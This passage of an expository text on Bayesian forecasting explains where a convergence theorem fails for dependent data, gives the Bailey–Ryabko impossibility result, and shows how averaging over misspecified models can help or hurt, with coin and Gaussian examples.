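Theorem 5 is also slightly stronger than its proof supports. The proof assumes that a hypothesis's error on the next observation never exceeds its long-run error rate. This is true for independent observations, where the one-step error is the same every time, but with dependent data a hypothesis can have a very low average error and still predict very badly after certain sequences of observations.

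After a million observations of the even process, nearly all the posterior weight is on Markov chains of order 28 or less. About one time in 16,000, the last 28 symbols are all 1s. If the run continues, the true probability of another 1 alternates between 1/2 and 1. Each of these chains uses at most the last 28 symbols, so it gives the same probability throughout the run, and some forecasts are wrong by at least about 1/4. These errors recur for ever because the order of the chains grows too slowly to exceed the length of the longest runs.

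The result does hold as an average over time. The product of the learner's forecasts is its integrated likelihood, which by Lemma 3 shrinks at a rate of at most h* relative to the truth. For the even process, the average extra surprise per observation and the fraction of symbols with large errors therefore both tend to zero.

Every forecasting method, Bayesian or not, fails in this way on some process. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, prove a theorem of Bailey and Ryabko that for any forecasting method there is a stationary process of 0s and 1s on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast is wrong by 1/4 or more infinitely often.

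The proof uses a process that climbs a ladder and, on most steps, has an even chance of falling back to the bottom, where it produces a 0. Each rung always produces the same symbol, but the past data contain no information about the symbol on a rung the process has not yet reached. When such a rung is next, the true probability of a 1 is 1/2 if its symbol is a 1 and 0 if its symbol is a 0. Whatever the method forecasts, one of these two symbols makes the forecast wrong by at least 1/4, and that symbol is chosen for rung after rung.

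Forecasts for such processes can still be accurate most of the time. *Forward estimation for ergodic time series* (2007) also gives a method that converges at every step if the true probabilities depend continuously on the past, meaning that very distant observations hardly matter. The even process does not meet this condition, because the next symbol after a long run of 1s depends on how long ago the run began.

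### Averaging models that are all wrong

When h* is above zero, Theorem 5 only limits the error. If a hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the coin is fair, h* is 0.0204, and the theorem allows a forecast of heads as high as 0.64. A learner can do better than this limit if its hypotheses make different mistakes.

Shalizi gives an argument for this and credits it to Scott Page. For log loss,

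extra loss of the average forecast = average extra loss of the hypotheses − diversity,

where diversity measures how much the hypotheses' forecasts differ on the kind of data that occur. It is never negative, so the average forecast is at least as good as the hypotheses are on average. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner considers only heads-probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each hypothesis loses 0.0204 nats a flip, but with equal weights their average forecast is exactly 1/2 and loses nothing.

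Under Bayes's rule, each flip moves the log odds between the two hypotheses by 0.405 nats in one direction or the other, so the log odds follow a random walk and the weights do not stay equal. After 10,000 flips, one hypothesis has more than 99 per cent of the weight in about nine runs out of ten, though neither is better than the other. The forecast is then close to 0.4 or 0.6. This does not happen with the repeating strings, because each flip rules out about half of them and the rest are still evenly split between predicting heads and tails on the next flip.

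*Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) makes the same criticism of Bayesian averaging in general. The posterior concentrates around the best single model, even when a wider mixture would predict better. The paper proposes a different posterior that stays more spread out.

More data can make the forecasts worse. *Better together?* (2017) considers a learner whose hypotheses are bell curves with variance 1 and different centres. Before seeing any data, the learner averages over the possible centres and forecasts a bell curve with variance 2. After a long run of data centred on zero, the forecast has variance 1. If the data actually have variance 2, as in Shalizi's example with two bell curves, the later forecast is worse than the first by 0.153 nats per observation. The paper also notes that in other cases a single parameter value predicts better than any mixture.

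Changing the prior weights may not help if the set of hypotheses is too small. Ryabko proves that when the set includes the true process, some Bayesian average over the set does nearly as well as any forecaster, with an extra loss that grows only logarithmically. When the true process lies outside the set, every Bayesian average may do worse than the best hypothesis by a constant amount per observation, even though some other forecaster could keep up with that hypothesis. Ryabko therefore recommends a set large enough to include the true process, even if the average loss per observation then stays above zero in the long run. The learner with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins typically loses about 16 nats over the first 1,000 fair flips. With a prior spread evenly over all possible biases, it would lose about 3 nats.
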